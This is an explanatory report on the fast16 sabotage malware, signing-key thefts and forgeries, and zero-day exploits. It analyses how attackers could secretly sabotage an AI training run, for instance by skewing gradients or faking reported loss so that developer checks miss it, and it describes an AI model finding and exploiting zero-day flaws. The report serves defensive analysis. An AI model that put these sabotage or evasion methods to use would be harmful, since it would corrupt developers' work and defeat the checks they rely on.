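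Even inside a program it targeted, fast16 usually did nothing. An engineer simulating a car crash on an infected computer would have got correct results. In the routines that Symantec could tie to a particular program, the code acted only in full-scale runs that used one of a few mathematical models for high explosives and had reached an advanced stage. Symantec concludes that these conditions fit simulations of nuclear weapons and little else. The conditions also made the malware hard to find by testing, because a textbook problem with a known answer would have produced the correct result.

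Once the conditions held, fast16 scaled down selected outputs, chiefly pressure. One of its three routines cut the value abruptly, and the other two reduced it gradually. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis published before Symantec's, describes the gradual method as having three regions. Below a starting point, the code leaves the true value unchanged. Between that point and a limit, it removes a steadily growing share, and beyond the limit the share stays constant.

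As an invented example, suppose the reduction starts when a quantity in the simulation reaches 100 and grows until it halves the output at 200. At 90 the engineer sees the true output, at 110 he sees 95% of it, and at 150 he sees 75%. The graph departs from the true curve gradually, without a jump. According to Reversemode, the code fixed these regions when the attack began and did not adjust them afterwards, so the false curve did not respond to how the rest of the simulation developed.

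### Why a second computer gave the same answer

An engineer who distrusts a result will usually run the calculation again on another machine. This catches a faulty chip or a damaged installation, because two computers are unlikely to fail in the same way. SentinelOne points out that it would also have exposed fast16 if the malware had stayed on one computer. The carrier therefore copied itself across the local network through ordinary Windows file sharing. Every infected computer then applied the same rules to the same program, and the results agreed. Matching results are evidence that a calculation is correct only if whatever might have corrupted the first machine could not also have reached the second.

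The carrier spread only to local addresses, so it was unlikely to reach a foreign antivirus company the way Stuxnet did. It also did not install itself if it found any of 18 security products. This protected the secret, but a computer with one of those products would have gone on giving correct results. SentinelOne assumes that the list reflected the products the attackers expected to find on the target's network.

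Other checks could have worked. A computer that had never been connected to the network would have given a different answer, and a different simulation program probably would have too. Symantec recommends that anyone worried about similar attacks list the drivers running on each machine, and such a list would have included one that nobody could account for. The Chinese security company Antiy reports in *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the driver had no digital signature. Windows did not yet require one. Stuxnet later used drivers signed with stolen certificates.

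Switching to another version of the same program should also have avoided the tampering, at least for a while. Rules that match one build often miss the next, because the compiler arranges the instructions differently. Symantec sorted the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, which suggests that the attackers followed the users' software changes over years. They also added support for at least one older build after a newer one. Symantec guesses that the users had blamed the new version for their strange results and gone back to an earlier one, and that the attackers then added rules for it.

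Symantec rightly calls this evidence anecdotal, since the attackers might simply have learnt late that one team had never upgraded. Zero Day notes that if the guess is right, the attackers were receiving fresh intelligence from inside the organisation. In that case, the engineers would also have had proof of the tampering for a time, because two versions of the software disagreed about the same problem, though such a disagreement looks like a software bug.

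### Would an expert have noticed?

David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, worked with Symantec on the analysis. He told Zero Day that results reduced by a few percent would not have looked unusual on a graph, but would still have persuaded engineers that their design had failed. He thinks the engineers would then have changed their equations or the design itself, and failed again.

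Symantec is less sure, saying that a layman might find the graphs reasonable but an expert might still see inconsistencies. The quantities in a physical simulation depend on one another, so lowering only one makes it inconsistent with the rest. Symantec even considers that the aim may have been only to make the software misbehave, sometimes noticeably.

Where the reduction was gradual, the two views are easier to reconcile, because a run that only just entered the affected range would have been slightly wrong and one that went far into it would have been badly wrong. The abrupt routine is harder to reconcile with Albright's account. Symantec's later analysis found far larger changes, which refutes Antiy's claim that they were often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit.

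Sources also disagree about whether the false results made designs look better or worse than they were. Reversemode guessed that they would make a material seem stronger than it was, so that something would break in use. Zero Day reports that they made good designs look like failures. Symantec leaves both possibilities open and expects delay in either case. Albright strongly doubts that the errors reached any real device, because the engineers would have seen that their results were bad and got stuck at that stage. This account has the advantage of explaining the changes of software. SentinelOne had earlier raised the possibility of catastrophic damage, but it had not yet established what the simulations were for.

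If he is right, the sabotage wasted the engineers' time and undermined their confidence. Guerrero-Saade told NPR's Fountain (2026) that the idea was "to drive these people nuts". An NPR podcast episode, Fountain and Beras's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, uses the term "epistemological warfare", meaning an attack on people's ability to trust what they know. None of this shows that the sabotage worked. No victim has come forward, and it is not clear that the victims ever found the code.

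### When, by whom and against whom

SentinelOne's title puts fast16 five years before Stuxnet, which is true only if you count to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Symantec puts the gap at about two years, counting to when Stuxnet first became active. Antiy agrees that fast16 came first, but by much less than five years. Zero Day calls the two contemporaneous because the attackers registered Stuxnet's control servers within about three months of compiling fast16.

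Most of this disagreement is about which events to compare. If they are genuine, the timestamps in fast16 show that its developers built this copy between June and August 2005. Nobody has established when it first ran on a victim's computer. The two projects seem to have overlapped, and fast16 was probably ready first.

The attribution rests largely on the NSA's list. The instruction to ignore fast16 implies that the agency knew of it and did not regard it as hostile, which points to the United States or an ally but doesn't show who wrote the code. SentinelOne adds that the developers' habits suggest engineers trained on older Unix systems, often found in government or military work, but many other programmers had the same background. Its report doesn't name a country. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in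 origin", while Zero Day says that the United States, Israel or another ally was likely responsible.

Antiy blames the US government outright and describes SentinelOne's publication as psychological warfare against Iran, but it offers no technical evidence about who wrote fast16 beyond what the other reports contain. Fountain reports that the CIA and the NSA declined to comment and that the Israeli military did not respond.

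The evidence that Iran was the target is circumstantial but fairly good. Academic publications show that Iranians were using both programs in those years, and Israel later obtained Iranian documents about Iran's weapons research. Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain Iran was the target. Albright's own words are more careful. He points to the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, but says he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran "a credible target".

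The timing complicates the case for Iran as the target. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, two years before the date on fast16. Israeli and German agencies believed that the programme had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations in place of physical tests. If he is right, the simulations would have been an attractive target, but the history is disputed. Researchers used Stuxnet's logs to name the companies it infected, but they have only one version of fast16's code and no comparable record of where it had been.

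### A simulation and a training run

SentinelOne calls fast16 a harbinger of attacks on "ultra expensive high-precision computing workloads" and gives physics, cryptography and nuclear research as examples. Training a large AI model is also expensive and, like a simulation, can run for a long time. Nobody can tell whether the model's billions of weights are right by looking at them. But training isn't high-precision work, so a saboteur would have to use a different method.

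A simulation of an explosion calculates each moment from the one before, and nothing corrects an error once it occurs. Training an AI model tolerates random errors better because later steps tend to make up for those in earlier ones. Each gradient is only a rough estimate even when the arithmetic is perfect, because it comes from a small sample of the data. Developers also commonly round many of the numbers to 16 bits or fewer to save time.

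Fast16's own trick would achieve little here. If an attacker multiplied every gradient by 0.9, the simple update rule would become

w_new = w_old − η × 0.9g

which is the same as training with a learning rate 10% lower. Adam, a widely used method for updating the weights, divides the running average of each gradient by a measure of its usual size, so a constant factor almost cancels out. To do lasting harm, the attacker would have to change the direction of the updates, for instance by shrinking some gradients and not others, and keep doing so in a consistent way. That takes more knowledge of the training run than a uniform reduction does.

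During training, the system also reports the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, and developers test checkpoints on questions with known answers. Weapons engineers who could not carry out physical tests had no such answers. Anyone with an uncompromised computer can also test a finished model outside the cluster. Those tests could still reveal a weak model if an attacker falsified the reported loss, as Stuxnet falsified the readings at Natanz.

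They can't show how good the model should have been. Developers often forecast the loss of a large run from a series of smaller ones, then compare the forecast with the result. If malware acted only in the largest runs, as fast16 acted only in full-scale simulations, the result would be worse than the forecast. If it weakened the small runs as well, the forecast would also be worse and might match the result, leaving the developers with a disappointing model and nothing to suggest sabotage.

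The engineers in 2005 could check a result by repeating the work on another computer, but few companies would pay for a large training run twice. They can recompute selected steps, but the second machine's software and chips both have to be independent of the first's. Two clusters that get their drivers and mathematical libraries from the same internal server could reproduce the same error exactly.

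## Stolen, forged and misused signing keys

Fast16 could use an unsigned driver, but later 64-bit versions of Windows require signed ones, and the firmware in many servers checks signatures too. An attacker who wants to run code at that level now needs a signature that these checks will accept. He can steal a publisher's signing key, forge a certificate, or slip his code into a program before the publisher signs it. Stealing a key that signs login tokens lets him enter a system as one of its ordinary users without installing anything. States have very probably used all of these methods, mostly for spying. Stuxnet is the only case below in which the attackers wanted to break something.

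### Keys stolen from hardware makers

The attackers behind Stuxnet needed the private keys that matched certificates belonging to the chip companies Realtek and JMicron. News reports usually say the certificates themselves were stolen, but certificates are public.

According to Symantec, the June 2009 version of Stuxnet had no signed drivers. On 25 January 2010 the attackers signed a driver with Realtek's key. VirusBlokAda reported the malware on 17 June, and the certificate authority Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, nearly six months after the attackers first used it. The next day the security company ESET found another Stuxnet driver, signed with JMicron's key. Verisign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July.

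Kaspersky's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 4* dates the JMicron driver to 14 July, two days before Realtek's certificate became invalid, so the attackers seem to have had a replacement ready. The replacement may have been of little use to them, since Kaspersky's monitoring network detected the driver only twice, in Russia and Ukraine, and its researchers could not find the program that was supposed to install it.

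Nobody has established how the attackers got the keys. Symantec suggests that someone may have walked into both companies and taken them, since the two had premises close together. Kaspersky guessed instead, in *Stuxnet and stolen certificates*, that a common password-stealing trojan had infected both companies, and that the attackers might have bought the keys from criminals.

The attackers behind Duqu 2.0, a set of hacking tools in use in 2014 and 2015, had a signing key from Foxconn, the world's largest contract manufacturer of electronics. Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 persistence module* describes a driver that the attackers signed on 19 February 2015 and installed on machines between a victim's internal network and the internet. The driver let them reach the internal network through traffic that looked like ordinary encrypted web browsing. Two years earlier, Foxconn had used the same certificate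 to sign harmless drivers for Dell laptops.

Kaspersky found no other malware signed with Foxconn's key, so it concluded that the key was not circulating among criminals. It thought the attackers had probably hacked Foxconn, but could not confirm this. Kaspersky also noticed that the group never used the same certificate in two attacks, and worried that the group might have a stock of others. The evidence would also fit a group with only one spare, so the size of any stock is unknown.

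### Flame's forged certificate

In May 2012, researchers discovered Flame, spying malware that had mostly infected computers in Iran. Once Flame was on one computer, it posed as Microsoft's update service to others on the same network. It switched them from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one and offered them a security patch that contained Flame. The patch had a valid signature that traced back to Microsoft, even though the attackers used no stolen key.

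The forgery exploited the fact that a signature covers only the hash of a file. If two inputs a and b satisfy

H(a) = H(b)

then a signature on a also fits b. In the toy example with the public key 33 and 3, the signature 16 fits every file whose hash is 4. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision. MD5, a hash function from 1991, has been unsafe since 2004, when researchers published the first collisions.

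The attackers behind the Flame malware prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. A Microsoft licensing service signed the first, which looked like an ordinary software licence. The attackers then copied the signature to the second, which allowed its holder to sign Windows code. The signature was still valid there because the hashes matched.

Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, worked out much of the method from the one certificate that survives. MD5 reads a file in blocks and carries a running value of 128 bits from each block to the next. The last running value is the hash. The attackers began with two different texts, P and P′, and calculated random-looking filler, C and C′, that brought the two running values together:

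H(P ‖ C ‖ S) = H(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S)

The sign ‖ means "followed by". The running values are equal after the filler, so adding the same ending S to both files gives equal hashes. To find the filler, the attackers tried many candidates until the difference between the two running values was one they could cancel, then cancelled it with four specially calculated pairs of blocks.

Fillinger and Stevens estimate that finding a single collision takes about 2^49.3 (some 690 trillion) runs of MD5's basic step, which is roughly 40,000 hours on one processor core or three days on 560 cores. A blind search would take almost 50,000 times as much computation. The attackers probably needed many collisions, because they had to predict details that Microsoft's server would add to the certificate. The security researcher Sotirov estimated in *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* that the forgery was 10 to 100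 times harder than an earlier academic demonstration.

Stevens at first spoke of "world-class cryptanalysis" in the Flame attack, but he and Fillinger later reconstructed it more fully and found no sign that it needed techniques better than the published ones. Several steps were less efficient than published methods. They report that malware experts are nearly certain a state built Flame, and cite a Washington Post article in which unnamed officials attributed it to the United States and Israel.

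Newer hash functions prevent this kind of forgery. Without a practical shortcut, finding a collision in SHA-256 would take about 2^128 steps, around 5 × 10^23 times the estimate for Flame. But software is protected only if it also rejects signatures that use the old function. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least 2008, but it overlooked the licensing service, and Windows kept accepting MD5 signatures.

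An attacker also has to design both inputs before anyone signs either. Even with MD5, he has no practical way to make a substitute for a file that others wrote and signed without his involvement.

### SolarWinds signed the attackers' code itself

In 2020 the American company SolarWinds distributed malware to its customers under its own signature. Its Orion software monitors networks and servers, so it often has extensive access to them. The intruders had been inside the company for at least nine months when they tested their method in October 2019, according to SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack*. They placed a program on the system that builds Orion from source code, and this program added a backdoor during the build. The stored source code stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the backdoor.

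SolarWinds published the altered versions between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded them. The company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of these customers. SecurityWeek reports that the US government counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Some accounts of the attack still give the number of victims as 18,000, which is more than a hundred times too high, because some customers never installed the update and the attackers ignored most of the rest. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* reports that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, is believed to have directed the hackers, and that the United States imposed sanctions on Russia.

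Customers who ran Orion on servers without internet access were safe because the backdoor could not contact its controllers. Being offline would not have protected them from sabotage, because malware such as Stuxnet can do damage without an internet connection.

### A Microsoft key that opened other people's mail

A login token is a short signed message that a service issues after a user signs in. When the user opens their mail, the mail server checks the token's signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone with the signing key can create a valid token for any user.

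In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using one of Microsoft's signing keys to break into email accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, links the group to the Chinese government. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

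The key dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for consumer accounts, where Microsoft replaced old keys by hand. Microsoft intended to retire it in March 2021, but stopped replacing consumer keys altogether that year after a replacement caused a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. Microsoft had also started to publish its consumer and business keys in a common list without properly updating the software that checks tokens, so business mail servers accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. The old key and this flaw together let the group open almost any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online mail service.

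State Department staff noticed the intrusion on 15 June through an alert they had written themselves, using a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not realise until 26 June that somebody else was signing its tokens.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its strongest evidence is that competitors already had defences that would have helped. Google, for example, records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token would be missing from the database even if its signature were valid.

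When the review ended in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had considered 46 explanations, including the use of a quantum computer. In September 2023 it had announced that the key probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised that it had never found a dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement for six months. The Board regards a theft by unknown means as much more serious than an ordinary theft because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed it.

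Administrators of a training cluster also log in with tokens. A saboteur with the key that signs those tokens could delete checkpoints or replace firmware under an administrator's name, leaving no malware to find.

### Leaks at the suppliers of AI hardware

The criminal group LAPSUS$ broke into Nvidia in 2022 and published stolen files, including two signing keys with their certificates. Within days, security researchers found malware with Nvidia's signature, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows has looser rules for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* explains that the Windows driver check also does not always enforce expiry or revocation. The keys mainly endangered older systems, because newer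 ones with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the computer, require a stricter kind of certificate for drivers. Most training servers run Linux, so the keys would have been more useful against administrators' office computers.

Leaked firmware keys are a more direct threat to a cluster. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) lists several leaks. In April 2023 a ransomware gang stole 1.5 terabytes of data from the computer maker MSI and published it. The files included 27 keys for signing firmware updates and four private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's check on firmware at startup. The Boot Guard keys affected 116 MSI devices. An earlier leak, in October 2022, exposed Boot Guard keys for products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. It is unclear whether that leak was accidental or deliberate.

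In 2024 the company Binarly discovered that computer makers had shipped products with a test key from the firmware company AMI, although the key's certificate included the words "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly named the problem PKfail. The test key served as the platform key, the master key of Secure Boot, and its private half had leaked in 2023. About 10% of the firmware that Binarly examined had the problem. By May 2025 Binarly had found no new products from that year with such a key.

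Binarly also found a test key in the baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware of some Supermicro servers. Supermicro replied that the key had never leaked and that it gave the key the same protection as its production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key never leaked but dispute that it had the same protection. Supermicro was still using the key months later.

AMD mistakenly used an example key from a public standard to check updates to its processors' microcode, their lowest-level instructions. Google researchers could therefore forge updates that AMD's processors, including its EPYC server processors, would accept. An attacker would first have needed privileged access to the machine.

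### OpenAI replaces its certificates twice

On 31 March 2026, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a popular software package, and released two versions with a backdoor. The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group. The automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of these versions, and it had access to the company's signing certificate and key material.

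OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that the attackers probably did not get the key, partly because of the order in which the steps ran. OpenAI replaced the key anyway. It found no misuse, and it could check this fairly well because Apple separately approves each new application, a process called notarisation. By default, a Mac blocks an application without this approval, even if its signature is valid. OpenAI reviewed the approvals issued under its name and found no unexpected ones.

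OpenAI blamed a configuration error. The process fetched one component by a label that can point to a new version at any time, instead of requesting a fixed version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. A minimum age would have given others a few days to discover the backdoor.

OpenAI was still introducing new settings to correct this in May 2026, when malware in packages from another open-source project, TanStack, infected two employees' computers that did not yet have them. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took some credentials from source code repositories that also held signing certificates for several of the company's products. OpenAI replaced the certificates and again found no misuse.

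Both incidents involved applications for customers, and OpenAI reports no effect on its models. They show that a poisoned package can get close to a signing key at a leading AI company even when no one has targeted that company.

| Case | Who was behind it | Misuse found |
|---|---|---|
| Realtek and JMicron, 2010 | US and Israel, according to press reports | Yes, sabotage |
| Flame, 2012 | Almost certainly a state | Yes, spying |
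| Foxconn, 2015 | Kaspersky names no country | Yes, covert access to networks |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia, according to the US government | Yes, spying |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Criminals | Yes, malware within days |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Group linked to China | Yes, spying |
| MSI, 2023 | Criminals | None that Matrosov and Pagani report |
| PKfail, 2024 | Makers' carelessness | None that Matrosov and Pagani report |
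| OpenAI (Axios), 2026 | North Korean group, according to Google | None |
| OpenAI (TanStack), 2026 | OpenAI names nobody | None |

The pattern partly reflects how these cases were discovered. Researchers uncovered most of the state operations by finding the malware, whereas the leaks became known when the files were published. A state that quietly copied MSI's keys from the published archive would not appear in the table.

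### What each defence leaves open

A hardware security module is a sealed device that creates a key and signs with it but never releases it, so an intruder who copies every file on the network still does not have the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends these modules, or at least isolated key storage, because the modules may not be able to handle the largest services. But a module cannot detect whether the file it signs is malicious, so it would not have helped SolarWinds. An intruder who controls a computer that is allowed to request signatures can have his own files signed for as long as he stays in the network.

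Requiring several people to approve each signature makes it harder for a fraudulent signing request to succeed. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of having bribed or hacked any given employee, requiring approval from any three of five employees reduces the risk from 10% for a key with a single holder to below 1%, provided the risks are independent. Often they are not, because each of the five usually sees only a file name and a hash, and all would have approved the SolarWinds update. The method also can't protect login tokens, which a large service issues too quickly for people to approve.

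Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen key is useful. The Board suggests replacing token keys about once a month, and under that rule the 2016 Microsoft key would have been useless by 2023. Short lifetimes are harder to apply to software because customers want to run programs long after their certificates expire. Publishers therefore add a trusted timestamp, and a computer accepts the file if the certificate was valid on that date. But the computer will also accept malware that a thief signed and timestamped before the certificate expired. Firmware makers often seem to neglect expiry dates anyway. Matrosov and Pagani scanned 21,610 firmware images that contained one particular Intel certificate, and it had expired in more than 67% of them, though they saw no danger in that instance.

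Public logs let the owner of a key see what a thief signs with it. The publisher enters each signature in a log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from, and users' computers refuse files that are not in it. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash covers everything. Each round halves the number of hashes, so about 30 are enough to prove that a file is in a log of a billion entries. A thief must therefore publish his signature or have his file rejected. The owner still has to read the log and recognise the entry as foreign, and some computers may install the file before that happens. An entry for the tampered Orion update would have looked normal, because SolarWinds itself signed the update.

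Reproducible builds would have caught that attack. If a program always compiles to exactly the same file, several parties can build it separately and compare hashes. SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments with separate login credentials and compares the results, so an attacker would have to break into all three and make the same change in each. The comparison can't detect malicious code that is already in the source or in a package that every builder downloads. For example, three builds with the malicious version of Axios would have matched. Customers also can't rebuild firmware themselves unless the maker publishes the source code, which few makers do.

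Publishers treat revocation as a last resort because it can also block legitimate software. Kaspersky knew of 124 harmless programs with JMicron's signature when Verisign revoked the certificate. In the Axios case, OpenAI gave its users about a month to update before it revoked the certificate, because Macs might otherwise have blocked its genuine applications. That delay was tolerable because Apple refused to approve anything new under the old certificate. A revocation also has no effect on a computer that never receives it. Matrosov and Pagani found that an industry body's list of banned startup programs had lacked several entries from Microsoft's list for more than six months, so any manufacturer that used the industry list left its customers exposed.

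### A stolen firmware key in a training cluster

Suppose a company trains models on 10,000 identical servers. The servers' manufacturer signs their firmware with key A, and every server checks that signature when it starts. In September the manufacturer learns that somebody copied the private half of the key in March.

Distrusting only firmware signed after March would not protect the operator, because a signature without an independent timestamp has no reliable date and the thief can backdate his firmware. The operator needs a list of hashes of genuine firmware, recorded before the theft, and should reject any firmware not on the list, even if its signature is valid. If the date of the theft is unknown, as it was at Microsoft, the list has to come from a source that the thief could not have altered at any time.

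The manufacturer revokes key A and any other keys certified with it. The operator replaces the administrators' passwords, network certificates and signing keys stored on the servers, because malicious firmware could have copied them.

To replace stolen key A, the manufacturer creates key B and issues an update that makes the servers trust B and reject A. The servers trust only A at this point, so the manufacturer has to sign the update with A, and the thief can sign a rival update. If the thief's firmware is already running on a server, it can falsely report that the update succeeded and remain in place. A technician should therefore use external equipment to write the new firmware directly to the memory chip of any suspect server. At 20 minutes per server, ten technicians working eight hours a day would need 42 working days for the whole cluster. They should reinstall the operating system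 and drivers from clean copies only after replacing the firmware, because infected firmware could alter the new installation.

A leaked key can't be revoked on some servers because manufacturers often burn a hash of the Boot Guard key permanently into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani give this as the reason devices with leaked keys were still in use in 2025. If the hardware has no spare slot for another key, the operator must replace the part or strictly limit who can change the firmware. The platform key in PKfail is easier to replace because it is not burnt in. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, refers owners to firmware updates and to a tool that replaces the key.

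**Recheck.** The technicians read the firmware back from a sample of servers, again with external equipment, and compare it with the list of hashes. A server's own report about its firmware is weaker evidence, since it depends on other keys that may also be at risk. Every checkpoint since March is also in doubt, even if its signature is valid. It is safest to return to a checkpoint from before the theft, but that means losing six months of training. Most companies would probably try to test the later checkpoints instead.

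An offline machine that is working correctly can keep trusting key A long after other machines have stopped. It checks each signature against its stored keys and revocation list, and that list is only as recent as the last copy someone carried in. The same applies to spare servers in a storeroom, boards away for repair, and old installation disks. A technician who installs a spare server in December adds a machine to the cluster that will still accept the thief's firmware.

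The operator can set offline machines to refuse new firmware unless their revocation list is recent, for example less than 30 days old. Someone must sign the list with a key other than A, and the machine needs a clock that an intruder can't turn back. Even then, the thief's signature can still work for up to a month, and if a courier is late with the list, the operator can't install an urgent security fix.

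## Zero-day exploits

An attacker without a stolen key can use a zero-day exploit to get past the software meant to keep them out. In 2026, AI models made the flaws behind such exploits far cheaper to find. Attackers and defenders can both use these models, and which side gains depends largely on how fast operators install fixes.

### From discovery to patch

Someone finds a flaw, such as a program writing outside its reserved memory. They then have to build an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something useful, like running their own code. They may hold the exploit for years, because every use gives a victim a chance to detect it. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw and publishes a patch, security specialists call it an n-day.

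A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Machines without the patch then become easier targets. People who report flaws therefore hold back the details to give users time to install the patch. Anthropic explains that they conventionally publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. Many machines stay exposed for much longer. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a finding by the Five Eyes intelligence allies that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure.

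The time before disclosure is harder to measure. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day flaws that a group of vulnerability researchers had collected. On average, 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). Building an exploit took about 22 days. Severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones (The Intercept, 2017), so an attacker could not easily predict which exploits would last.

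RAND put the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw at about 5.7% a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance over an average lifetime is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^6.9 ≈ 0.33

so an attacker could expect to keep two flaws out of three to himself for that long. Discoveries may come in clusters, however. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that lay unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

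Exploits stop working when the software around them changes. RAND estimated that keeping at least five weapons working for five years would cost one cyber weapons programme between $125 million and $375 million.

### Why Stuxnet used several flaws

A single flaw is rarely enough for an attacker to reach the target. Code from a USB stick normally runs with the permissions of whoever plugged it in, which may not be enough to install a driver. In that case, the attacker needs a second flaw to gain full control of the computer and perhaps a third to reach another computer. Symantec found that, besides its four unpatched Windows flaws, Stuxnet exploited a fifth that Microsoft had already fixed.

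| Windows flaw | Use in Stuxnet | Earlier history | Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | Start from a USB stick | A trojan called Zlob used it in November 2008 | August 2010 |
| Print spooler | Spread over a local network | The magazine *Hakin9* described it in April 2009 | September 2010 |
| Two privilege flaws | Gain full control of a computer | No earlier use or description reported | After September 2010 |
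| Server service | Spread over a local network | The Conficker worm used it | Before Stuxnet |

An exploit chain fails if any exploit in it fails. If three flaws each have an independent 90% chance of surviving the year, the chance that all three survive is 73%. The attackers behind Stuxnet reduced this risk by using alternatives. For example, before they used the shortcut flaw, they started Stuxnet from USB sticks through AutoRun, an ordinary Windows feature.

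Sources differ on how many zero-days Stuxnet used because the print spooler flaw had already been made public. Prince (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm*, counts three zero-days plus the print spooler flaw, which Microsoft did not know about even though it had been mentioned publicly in 2009. Four is the better answer, since Microsoft had no patch for any of the flaws when the attackers used them. But Microsoft could have fixed the print spooler more than a year earlier if someone there had read about the flaw in *Hakin9*. The shortcut flaw was not strictly secret either, because Zlob's developers had it first, although nobody recognised it in their code until Stuxnet was discovered.

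### How many attackers use today

Google's threat intelligence group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. By this definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports an average of 11 a month from January to August 2026, up from eight a month in 2025, with 22 in August alone.

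Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) attributes 15 of the 42 (36%) to state espionage groups, nine to criminals, and 18 to commercial spyware vendors, which typically sell to governments. Charrier and colleagues linked at least ten zero-days to groups connected with China.

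These figures cover only detected exploits, so they may miss a state that saves an exploit for a single act of sabotage. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups were in security appliances and devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. Most of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that would record an intrusion, so a cluster's operator has little visibility into the equipment that separates the cluster from the outside. Charrier and colleagues also describe a campaign linked to China in which intruders stole technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which could help them find new flaws in products that others rely on.

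### What AI models changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too dangerous to release generally. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to test the guess. They gave each copy of the model a different file and had another copy check the results.

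One of the flaws was a 16-year-old mistake in FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the pieces, or slices, of each video frame and had reserved one number to mean "no slice". A frame with more than 65,000 slices would reach that number and make the program write outside its memory. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so reviewers had missed the mistake, as had automated tests that ran the faulty line of code five million times. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

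Another search found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let outsiders crash computers running it. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Exploit writing improved even more. In repeated attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, compared with twice for Anthropic's previous model.

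Outsiders have questioned how much these results are worth. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, found that about five months after the announcement Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings but listed only 202 as fixed in its public ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model's exact rating in 89% of 198 cases. The maintainers' ratings deserve more weight because maintainers know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better at this than other models.

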